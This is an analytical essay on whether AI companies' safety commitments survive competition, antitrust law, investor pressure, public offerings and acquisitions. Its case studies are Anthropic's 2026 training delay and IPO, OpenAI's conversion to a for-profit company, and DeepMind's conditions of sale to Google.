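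He announced costlier steps on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company would use the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. After training a model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using that model for research on improving later ones.

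Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities and got a median of two to three days, which it thought was slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The figure is so small largely because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. The group estimated that the 14-day wait would have a larger effect, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress. Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days, which the group expects would delay those milestones by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively.

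Those estimates cover what the public gains and leave out the cost to Anthropic. On LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, a reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that moving so many researchers was costly in itself. Investors did not seem alarmed. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

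No published promise is known to have forced the delay, and Anthropic had given up its promise to pause nine months earlier. The race model offers a possible explanation, that leaders have room to be careful. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed in September that Anthropic was winning the race. If its lead made the delay possible, the restraint may not outlast the lead, and the delay would not show that the promise was unnecessary. Amodei still considers a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead, but he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

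Amodei also thinks competition can favour safety, an idea he calls the Race to the Top. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, other companies become much more interested in the practice. If this is right, the recruits a company gains partly offset the disadvantage of limiting itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked the mechanism but suspected that some candidates cite a practice because they want the job. His larger objection was that Anthropic must stay near the front of AI development to have this influence, and so encourages others to race towards more powerful AI as well as better practices.

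Moonshot, a Chinese company, provided the clearest measurement of how much capability an AI company loses by showing restraint. It removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement it could have had on that test. Even so, Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first among models with public weights in early December.

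Moonshot was probably able to withhold these skills because it gave up little by doing so. The small sacrifice also limits the benefit, because a model that scores 81% is far more useful to an attacker than the one it replaced, and anyone who downloads the weights can try to train the missing skills back in. Still, the case is evidence against the common assumption that Chinese developers will never hold anything back.

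### Why companies cannot simply promise each other

The natural solution to a collective action problem is a joint promise, in which each company agrees to slow down if the others do. In the United States, such a promise is legally risky because the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to delay better products looks a lot like an agreement to restrict output.

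Karpf noted that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. On 18 September, days after the essay was published, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that the subscribers claimed the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement.

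The subscribers will have difficulty making their case if they can cite only public statements. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs need facts suggesting an actual agreement, and that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough. An explicit agreement between companies would be far more vulnerable to legal challenge. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) the engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger and left any exception to Congress. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is unsafe would be making much the same argument.

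Amodei had acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, and he asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman replied that safety work did not have to wait for one. Both can be right, because a company needs no waiver to improve its own safeguards but may need one to agree with rivals on a common pace. Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption and preferred guidance from regulators. A safety exemption could also protect agreements to keep prices high or newcomers out.

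A company can still publish a conditional promise on its own, as Anthropic did when it offered to follow its industry-wide recommendations if others did. To act on that promise, it has to know whether its rivals are complying, but exchanging details of training plans with them would give antitrust plaintiffs stronger evidence than the published promise does. An independent evaluator or a regulator could check each company separately and report only whether it had complied.

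## Investors and OpenAI's change of legal form

Keeping pace with rivals costs billions of dollars, and a company that promises restraint usually has to raise that money from investors who expect a return. Investors seldom ask a company outright to break a promise, but they can make it harder to keep, for example by making new funding conditional on a change in the company's legal form. Employees who own shares lose money when a cautious decision lowers the company's value, and both employees and investors can threaten to leave. Once a company's shares trade on a stock exchange, it must also publish its results every quarter, and shareholders who dislike an expensive safety decision can sell their shares.

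OpenAI is the most instructive case because it started with no investors at all.

### From donations to capped profits

OpenAI's founders incorporated it in Delaware in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can) benefits all of humanity. A nonprofit has no owners, so nobody could demand a profit, but OpenAI also couldn't sell shares. It collected only about $130 million in donations, far less than it thought it needed for computing power.

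In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control and capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their money, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and had committed about $13 billion by 2023.

OpenAI's investors could profit if the company dropped its commitment to cap their returns, and they stood to gain more as the company became more successful. If a $10 million stake grew to $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion under the cap and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion. Without the cap, the investor would keep all $3 billion.

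### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". The board had the legal right to do this. Microsoft had no vote and no seat on the board, and the other investors had no formal way to object.

Within three days of Altman's removal, Microsoft had offered jobs to him and to any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Many also had money at stake, because the investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. Altman was back by 22 November, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

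The employees had the most leverage. Their threat to leave was credible because Microsoft had offered to hire them, already had rights to OpenAI's technology and could supply the chips. If the board had held out, the nonprofit would have controlled a company with hardly any staff.

The crisis over Altman's dismissal may not have been a contest between safety and profit. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's new board, concluded in March 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The employees' motives were probably mixed too, since the board had told them very little and many of them liked Altman. Still, a board that cannot dismiss a chief executive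 it distrusts will struggle to hold him to the company's commitments.

Fortune (2026) counted only three for-profit companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, that had ever given guardians of a mission the power to override investors. The count appeared in its article on *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School.

### Money that depended on a conversion

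In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion, and investors reportedly obtained the right to ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert to a more conventional company within two years. In March 2025 it announced a round of up to $40 billion led by SoftBank, a Japanese investment group. That round could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, resisted OpenAI's initial plan, which would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who for OpenAI are "all of humanity". Jennings opened a review in October 2024 and hired her own lawyers and financial adviser. OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit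 would stay in control, after pressure from Jennings and Rob Bonta, California's attorney general.

SoftBank went ahead anyway. This suggests that investors cared more about removing the cap and owning ordinary shares than about who appointed the directors.

OpenAI completed the conversion on 28 October 2025. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation without a cap on returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to additional shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. As part of the new arrangement with Microsoft, OpenAI contracted to buy another $250 billion of Azure cloud services, according to Fortune (2025).

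Both attorneys general agreed not to object, on conditions. California's are in a signed agreement, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), and largely match Delaware's. The nonprofit kept these powers:

| Subject | What the nonprofit can do | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Directors | Appoint and remove the corporation's directors | Only two of the nonprofit's own directors have to stay off the corporation's board |
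| Mission | Block any change to the corporation's stated mission | The mission is broad enough to support many business decisions |
| Sale | Block a takeover or a sale of major assets | California gets 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents, but no veto |
| Voting shares | Block most new shares that carry a vote on directors | There are exceptions, including some shares issued in acquisitions |
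| Releases | Require safeguards or halt a release through its Safety and Security Committee, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it | The committee has to be willing to use the power |

On safety and security issues, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is stricter than the usual duty of directors of a public benefit corporation, which is to balance the two. The rule's reach depends on what counts as a safety issue. Releasing a model that could help someone make a weapon clearly counts, but letting a police force use the model for surveillance might not, and OpenAI's directors could treat it as an ordinary commercial matter.

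The nonprofit's powers also depend on a special class of shares, which its board can give up. The agreement gives the nonprofit the "sole" power to appoint directors but does not use that word for removing them, so others may also have the power to remove directors.

The agreement is nevertheless much firmer than a published principle. Unlike most AI companies' promises to the public, it has two officials who can sue over it, because, according to *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, both attorneys general reserved the right to go to court. OpenAI can't end the agreement without California's written consent, and a San Francisco court would hear any dispute.

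### Whether the change funds the mission

OpenAI justified the conversion by arguing that its mission requires enormous amounts of computing power, which donors will never pay for and investors will not fund on unusual terms. If OpenAI had kept the cap on investors' returns and run out of money, the nonprofit would have had full control of an irrelevant company. OpenAI also argued that the conversion would benefit the foundation. The foundation's shares were worth about $130 billion at the time, making it one of the richest charities in the world, and it announced an initial $25 billion commitment to health research and to making society more resilient to AI.

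OpenAI did get the capital, and it could hardly have stayed at the front of AI development without it. But this justifies the change of legal form only if the mission requires OpenAI to be at the front. This justification also changes the nonprofit's purpose from directing how a powerful technology develops to giving away the money that technology earns.

Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's remaining control "illusory". He saw "no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the for-profit", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. The board's failed dismissal of a popular chief executive in November 2023 supports his view. But halting one release is a much smaller step, and employees are less likely to revolt over it.

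The foundation's shareholding also gives it a financial reason not to halt a release. If halting a release lowered OpenAI's value by 5%, a foundation with $130 billion in shares would lose $6.5 billion that it could have spent on medical research. Its directors could sincerely believe that letting the release go ahead was the charitable choice.

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and was one of its main early donors, sued in 2024 to challenge the change, arguing that Altman and others had betrayed the charitable purpose he had given money to support. OpenAI replied that he wanted to hold back a competitor to his own company, xAI. In May 2026 a jury rejected the suit, in which Musk had sought $150 billion (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict leaves the new structure in place unless a higher court overturns it. The jury had to decide one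 donor's claims, so its verdict doesn't establish that the conversion was good for the public. The attorneys general, who negotiated before the conversion took effect, got more out of OpenAI than Musk did by suing.

### Anthropic's investors and its public offering

Anthropic's private investors had already faced a test in early 2026, when the company's refusal to drop its limits on military use led to a dispute with the Pentagon. *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (Mathews, 2026) reports conflicting views from six current or former investors. One disagreed with Anthropic's position, while another thought the publicity would be a "net positive" and that the company was right either way. Two large backers, Lightspeed and Iconiq, contacted other investors to look for a solution. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly declined to take Anthropic's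 side when he met the defence secretary.

Anthropic did not give way. The contract at stake was worth about $200 million, roughly 1% of its annual revenue, and investors who disagree with one another can put only weak pressure on a company.

One prospective investor, the venture firm 1789 Capital, dropped a plan to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in Anthropic during the company's conflict with the Trump administration. The firm was founded to combine investing with conservative political values, and Donald Trump Jr. became a partner in November 2024, according to Reuters' *Trump-linked venture fund 1789 Capital tops US$1 billion in assets* (2025). Anthropic had just raised $30 billion and had little trouble replacing the money. The loss would have done much more harm to a company with fewer willing investors.

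Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. The Associated Press, in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), put the base offering at 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion. The shares closed 17% higher on the first day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s VC Investors Aren’t Letting Go* reported that at least four venture capital firms stood to make at least ten times their money.

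Anthropic's spending commitments may constrain it more than its shareholders do. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put its computing commitments at $750 billion. A filing a week later disclosed about $895 billion in total future spending commitments, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after a profit the quarter before, and blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

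The loss is small for a company of this size. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the offering, so it does not need an immediate rescue. But some of its computing agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand, and missing certain obligations could trigger defaults on others. If Anthropic paid the $895 billion evenly over ten years, it would owe about $1.7 billion a week whether or not it had a new model to sell. A long pause would therefore cost far more than it would have in 2023, when Anthropic first promised to pause if its safeguards fell short.

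### What Anthropic told shareholders

A company going public must give investors a prospectus describing its business and risks. On the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company told investors that it must balance their financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. It did not promise to put that purpose first. Shareholders who buy after reading this will find it hard to complain if Anthropic gives up profit for safety, but the wording would also cover a decision to favour profit. Experts cited in Ortutay's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) said the company had wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society.

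In the risk section of its S-1 filing, Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that its success depends on building the best models. It said the models' capabilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. It also admitted that its safeguards against misuse "are incomplete" (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). Anthropic told investors that it could lose customers because of its stand against the Pentagon (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026).

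Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the company had written very little about the risks to everyone else. This is largely because a prospectus is meant to inform potential investors, and its warnings also protect the company if they sue. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and he took the filing to mean that it would not slow down unless the whole industry did. Five weeks after filing, and eleven days after going public, Anthropic unilaterally delayed training its next model. The prospectus was evidently a poor guide to what the company would do, at least while its shares were doing well.

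Anthropic's public shareholders can't outvote its founders, who hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. A Long-Term Benefit Trust with no financial stake elects most of the board. These arrangements protect Anthropic from the kind of pressure that changed Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods. Etsy went public in 2015 as a certified B Corp, a label that the nonprofit B Lab gives to companies meeting its social and environmental standards. In May 2017 a hedge fund with a small stake, black-and-white Capital, attacked Etsy's spending. The board replaced the chief executive, and the company cut more than a fifth of its staff within months. B Lab required Etsy to become a public benefit corporation to keep its certification. Etsy declined, and in November 2017 said it would give up the label.

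Etsy's share price had been weak and its costs were high, so the hedge fund may only have sped up changes that were coming anyway. Public shareholders also do not always resist a company becoming a public benefit corporation. Veeva Systems, a software company that went public in 2013, made the change in 2021.

Anthropic is already a public benefit corporation, the legal form that Etsy refused, and no hedge fund can take over its board. Its employees are more likely to put pressure on it, as OpenAI's employees did to their company in 2023. Many of them own shares whose value they can now check every day, and by Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees can together overrule Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

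## DeepMind's conditions of sale to Google

A company that buys another outright gets all the votes, whereas public shareholders seldom act together. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, who founded the AI company DeepMind in London in 2010, tried to prepare for this by making limits on the use of their technology a condition of its sale to Google in January 2014. They then spent years looking for a way to enforce such limits against Google.

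### What the founders asked for

The founders wanted a ban on military use and an ethics board to oversee the technology. Hassabis confirmed both conditions a year after the sale, in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy.

Accounts of the ban differ. Hassabis told Levy that it covered military and intelligence purposes. TIME described it in 2024 as a promise that Google would never use DeepMind's AI for "military or surveillance purposes". *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025) described it as a pledge against "military or weapons purposes". The differences matter because these categories don't fully overlap. Software that transcribes intercepted phone calls for a spy agency is an intelligence tool but not a weapon, and software that schedules an army's truck repairs is military but not a surveillance tool. Neither company has published the ban's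 wording.

The terms were apparently set out in a contract. Perrigo put it to Hassabis that he had signed one barring military use, and Hassabis did not dispute it. According to 9to5Google's summary of a 2019 profile in The Economist's *1843* magazine, the two companies signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" in the year before the sale. The agreement reportedly stopped Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and gave an ethics board sole control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI) that DeepMind created. This would be a remarkable concession, but the account of the agreement comes from one anonymous person.

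| Term | Evidence | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| No military use | Hassabis's own statements | The wording, how long it lasted, and who could enforce it |
| An ethics board | Hassabis's own statements | The official list of members and their powers |
| Board control of any AGI | One anonymous source | Whether the term is still in force |
| No unilateral control of DeepMind's intellectual property | One anonymous source | What Google would have needed to do to get consent |

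DeepMind had the most leverage before the sale, because it could refuse to sell and had another bidder. Hassabis turned down a higher offer from Mark Zuckerberg, according to Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026). Founders who accept a lower price probably care about something besides money, though Hassabis may also have thought Google was a better place to do research.

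Google gave up very little by accepting DeepMind's conditions in 2014. DeepMind had no military business to lose, so the ban on military use would become expensive only if the company succeeded. The ethics board was supposed to control a technology that did not exist.

The arrangement was also basically weak because Google had made its promise to a company it would own. Under British company law, a majority shareholder can remove a company's directors by a simple vote, so Google could have replaced DeepMind's directors if they had tried to sue over a broken term. The founders might have been able to sue as sellers, depending on the contract, but they would have been suing their employer and would have struggled to show a financial loss. Schelling's house buyer avoided this problem by making his bet with a third person. A promise made in an acquisition needs somebody outside the merged company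 who can enforce it, and no known term of the DeepMind sale gave an outsider that right.

### The ethics board

The ethics board might have become that outsider. According to TIME, it met only once.

The New York Times reported in 2023 that the board met in August 2015 at SpaceX, the rocket company run by Elon Musk, who attended. That December, Musk co-founded OpenAI to compete with Google. A board can't easily oversee a company's most sensitive research when one of its members is a competitor, and in 2015 few people understood advanced AI well enough to serve without having their own interests in it. These conflicts of interest were a reason to replace a member, but they don't explain why the board never met again.

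The board could work only if Google's executives attended and DeepMind's researchers shared their plans. Once DeepMind had sold itself, it could no longer walk away from the deal. It could complain, or its founders could resign, but resigning over a missed meeting would have been extreme.

TIME reported that Google's 2018 AI principles replaced the board. The 2014 term, as Hassabis and TIME described it, ruled out all military use, whereas the principles ruled out weapons but expressly allowed other work with armed forces. This narrowed the original ban, even if nobody ever formally cancelled it. The founders had negotiated the 2014 term, but Google could rewrite the principles without asking them, and in 2025 it removed the weapons exclusion.

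### The health panel

In 2016, DeepMind launched a unit to work with Britain's National Health Service (NHS) and set up an independent panel to review the unit's work. One London hospital trust had given DeepMind access to about 1.6 million patients' records for an app that warned doctors of kidney injury. The panel was much more active than the ethics board, publishing annual reports in 2017 and 2018.

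In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the team behind the app would move to Google. It said the panel had been designed for a British unit and was unlikely to suit a global one. In April 2019 Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Google was dissolving the panel. Members had reportedly disagreed with the company over their access to information, the force of their recommendations and DeepMind's independence from Google. Earlier that month Google had cancelled a new external council on AI after an outcry over some of its members.

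DeepMind's explanation is reasonable up to a point, because a panel of British reviewers was a poor fit for a worldwide health business, but Google could have broadened the panel instead of closing it. Google did not need the consent of the members, whose only leverage was publicity.

Unlike the panel of reviewers, the hospitals could refuse the transfer to Google because they held contracts with DeepMind. Google needed each trust's agreement to take over its contract. Most trusts agreed in 2019, but Yeovil District Hospital, a small hospital, did not.

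### Project Mario

More ambitiously, DeepMind's leaders also sought to change who controlled the company. They had an opening in 2015, when Google reorganised itself under a new parent company, Alphabet, and began to separate its newer businesses from its search engine. Patel notes in *Inside Google's big AI shuffle* that Alphabet ran DeepMind as a separate company. However, Alphabet still owned all of DeepMind and could end the arrangement at any time.

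The talks about a firmer separation became known as Project Mario. The fullest account is Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026). Mallaby had unusually close access to Hassabis, so the book is well informed but probably covers more of DeepMind's side than Alphabet's.

One proposal was a nine-member board, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. If decisions took a simple majority, either company would need two independent votes besides its own three. For example, if Alphabet wanted to sell a DeepMind system to an army and DeepMind objected, Alphabet would have to persuade two independents, whereas under full ownership it had to persuade nobody. The independents would decide every serious dispute between the companies, so how they were chosen would matter more than anything else in the design. Alphabet would also have had to give up its power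 as owner to dismiss the board, or the board would have been only advisory.

DeepMind's leaders also proposed a partial spinout and a legal structure used by nonprofit groups, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which cites The Wall Street Journal. In Britain, such groups often use a company limited by guarantee, which has members but no shareholders, so nobody can buy a majority stake. Under a structure like this, Alphabet would have gone from owning DeepMind to funding it and perhaps licensing its work.

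Parmy Olson, who wrote the Journal's story, later reported in her book *Supremacy* (2024) that the plans involved about $15 billion from Google over ten years for a laboratory it would no longer control. DeepMind would have depended on a single funder, and Google's ability to stop paying would have given it a good deal of influence whatever the charter said. OpenAI's nonprofit, by contrast, had full control in its early years but too little money.

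All of these plans needed the agreement of Alphabet, which stood to lose by them. DeepMind's main leverage was that Hassabis and his researchers could leave. Their value had risen sharply in March 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. The win made their threat to leave more serious, but it also gave Alphabet more reason to keep the company.

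DeepMind's financial dependence on Alphabet weakened the threat of a walkout. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent company wrote off about £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt that year. Most of DeepMind's revenue came from other Alphabet companies. Researchers who walked out would have needed someone else to pay for their salaries and computers, and would have had to leave behind the code they had written. OpenAI's employees had a much better alternative in 2023, because Microsoft already had rights to OpenAI's technology and had offered them all jobs. Suleyman, who had helped lead the push for DeepMind's independence, left for Google in 2019.

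Alphabet ended the talks in April 2021, Singh reported. An ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would instead review DeepMind's work. According to *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, the underlying conflict was that Google was covering DeepMind's large losses and badly wanted to make money from its researchers.

Alphabet's refusal is easy to defend on commercial grounds. Alphabet had bought DeepMind, financed it for seven years and was being asked to hand over what might become its most valuable technology. Its directors would have had trouble justifying that to shareholders. This is a good reason to settle such terms before a sale, when the buyer can still lower the price to reflect them.

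The outcome also casts some doubt on the 2019 account of the review agreement. If DeepMind already had a contract that kept Google from controlling its intellectual property and put any AGI under an ethics board, it had strong leverage and less need for a new structure. Either the agreement was weaker than the anonymous source believed, or the founders did not think they could enforce it.

### The merger with Google Brain

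After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google declared a "code red" to protect its search business. In April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. In *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, Alba and Love (2023) described the merger as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind in the AI race.

As DeepMind's owner, Google could order the merger, although it would have been foolish to do so without Hassabis. He became chief executive of the combined unit, Google DeepMind, and gained many more researchers and a central role in Google's products. He had some leverage because Google urgently needed a competitive model, but there is no public evidence that he used it to renew the 2014 terms. He may have judged that he could do more good by running all of Google's AI work than by protecting the independence of part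 of it.

The merger made the old ban on military use of DeepMind's technology much harder to apply. In 2014 it was fairly clear which technology came from DeepMind. Once the two groups were building the Gemini models together and Google was selling them through its cloud business, the ban would have covered Google's main AI product, and keeping the promise meant giving up an entire market. Google did not need to repudiate the ban, because the reorganisation had left no separate DeepMind technology for it to cover.

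### The staff letter of 2024

Nearly 200 employees, about 5% of Google DeepMind, signed a letter dated 16 May 2024 asking the company to end its military contracts. TIME, which obtained the letter, had reported the month before that Google supplied cloud computing and AI services directly to Israel's defence ministry. Google provided these services under Project Nimbus, a larger agreement with the Israeli government.

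TIME's story mentioned the 2014 promise, but in the passages it quoted from the letter, employees appealed to Google's AI principles. That was probably sensible, because anybody could read the principles, while few employees can have seen the sale contract, and it gave them no rights. But the principles were a weaker basis for the request, since they allowed Google to have military customers.

The signatories demanded that DeepMind's leaders investigate whether armed forces and weapons makers were using Google's cloud, cut off military users' access to DeepMind's technology, and create a new body to prevent such use in future. The last demand was close to what the founders had sought ten years earlier.

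Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, replied at a staff meeting in June that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that Google's terms of service legally bound its cloud customers, according to notes that TIME reviewed. The first assurance covered DeepMind's own work, but the employees were mainly worried about what Google sold. Several Google workers told TIME that, for privacy reasons, the company could see little of what government customers did on its systems. Google might therefore be unable to tell whether a customer was breaking the terms.

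Google maintained that it followed its principles and that the Nimbus work was not meant for secret or military tasks related to weapons or intelligence. The letter had already objected that this did not deny that the technology could enable violence or surveillance. In August, three months after the letter, four people familiar with the matter said Google had met none of its demands.

The signatories had less leverage than their scarce skills might suggest, because five per cent of the staff could embarrass the company but not stop its work. They had written to DeepMind's managers, who may not have had the power to agree anyway. One employee had told TIME in April, "I do think this isn't really our decision any more."

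### Hassabis's account

Perrigo asked Hassabis in 2025 whether he had compromised on military use for the chance to build AGI. "No, I don't think so," Hassabis answered. He cited a more dangerous world and powerful models that anyone could download, as he had in February when Google dropped its weapons exclusion. He added that working with governments also let DeepMind work with regulated industries such as banking and health care.

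These are serious reasons for changing a promise made in 2014, when there were no such models and Europe was more peaceful, but they are less convincing as evidence that nothing changed. Hassabis said "Nothing's changed about our principles" and that they had always required the benefits to substantially outweigh the harm. That test is in Google's 2018 principles, but the term he had described to Levy was a ban, which would apply whatever the balance of benefit and harm.

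His view of oversight had also changed. In 2014 he wanted an ethics board that could constrain Google. In February 2025 he told Axios he was comfortable that Google had "the right committees" and the right senior people to think through the trade-offs. He was one of those people, so the safeguard depended partly on him keeping his job.

Hassabis gave up the job on 5 August 2026. *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, by Hassabis and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. Hassabis wrote that he wanted time to focus on "the big picture". The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages* cited a Semafor report that nobody had forced him out and that he had stepped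 back from daily operations about a year earlier.

In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), three DeepMind engineers said the lab was losing some of its independence because it no longer had its own chief executive. One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Google disputed this and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and its research autonomy. Both descriptions may be accurate, since research autonomy does not include a say over customers. In April, Google had signed a contract that let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose.

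Later in August, Google moved DeepMind's responsibility team, about 90 people, into the department that handles lobbying and public policy. The team tests whether Google's models could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), summarising a Wall Street Journal report, said staff had warned managers that the move would make them less independent and less informed about what the Gemini teams were building.

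## What other mergers, hirings and bankruptcies did to promises

DeepMind's founders at least obtained terms from their buyer, but companies make most promises to users, staff or the public, who have no part in the sale. Long before the AI industry existed, economists explained why a buyer might profit from breaking such promises.

### Why takeovers wear promises down

Shleifer and Summers (1988), in *Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers*, studied implicit contracts, which are understandings that no court will enforce, such as an assurance that loyal staff will keep their jobs. A company benefits from being trusted because workers and suppliers put in more effort. Later, keeping the promise costs the company money. The managers who made it still feel bound by it, so shareholders can gain by selling to someone who will replace the managers and break it. Part of the buyer's premium therefore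 comes at the expense of the people who relied on the promise.

Shleifer and Summers restricted their theory to hostile takeovers and warned against testing it on friendly ones. Google's purchase of DeepMind was friendly, so the theory fits AI companies only loosely. In a friendly sale the founders usually stay on, and a promise may last until they leave or lose an argument over it.

Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, asked why shareholders who care about social harm would sell to a bidder who does not. In their example, a company can make $100 cleanly, or $150 while causing $60 of pollution damage. The clean choice leaves society $10 better off, and a shareholder who gives enough weight to the damage would vote for it.

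Suppose a bidder who cares only about money offers $120 for the company and announces that, if he wins, he will buy any remaining shares at $110. A small shareholder knows that her decision will almost certainly not affect the outcome. If the bid succeeds, she gets $120 by accepting and $110 by refusing. If it fails, she still gets $120 by accepting and can buy her shares back at $100. So everybody sells, and the bidder makes $30 by switching to the dirty method. A buyer with the opposite values would have to pay at least $150 for a dirty company, which would be worth $100 after he cleaned it up. Hart and Zingales called this one-way movement from clean to dirty "amoral drift".

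They added that the drift is probably weaker than it once was. American law now makes it hard to offer holdouts a much lower price, and boards have defences that force a bidder to win a vote. The founders of a private company can also refuse to sell if they have the votes.

### WhatsApp's assurances to its users

Facebook, now called Meta, bought the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014 for $22 billion. WhatsApp co-founder Brian Acton later said he "didn't have the full clout to say no" because he had to think about the investors and his own minority stake, Fortune (2019) reported.

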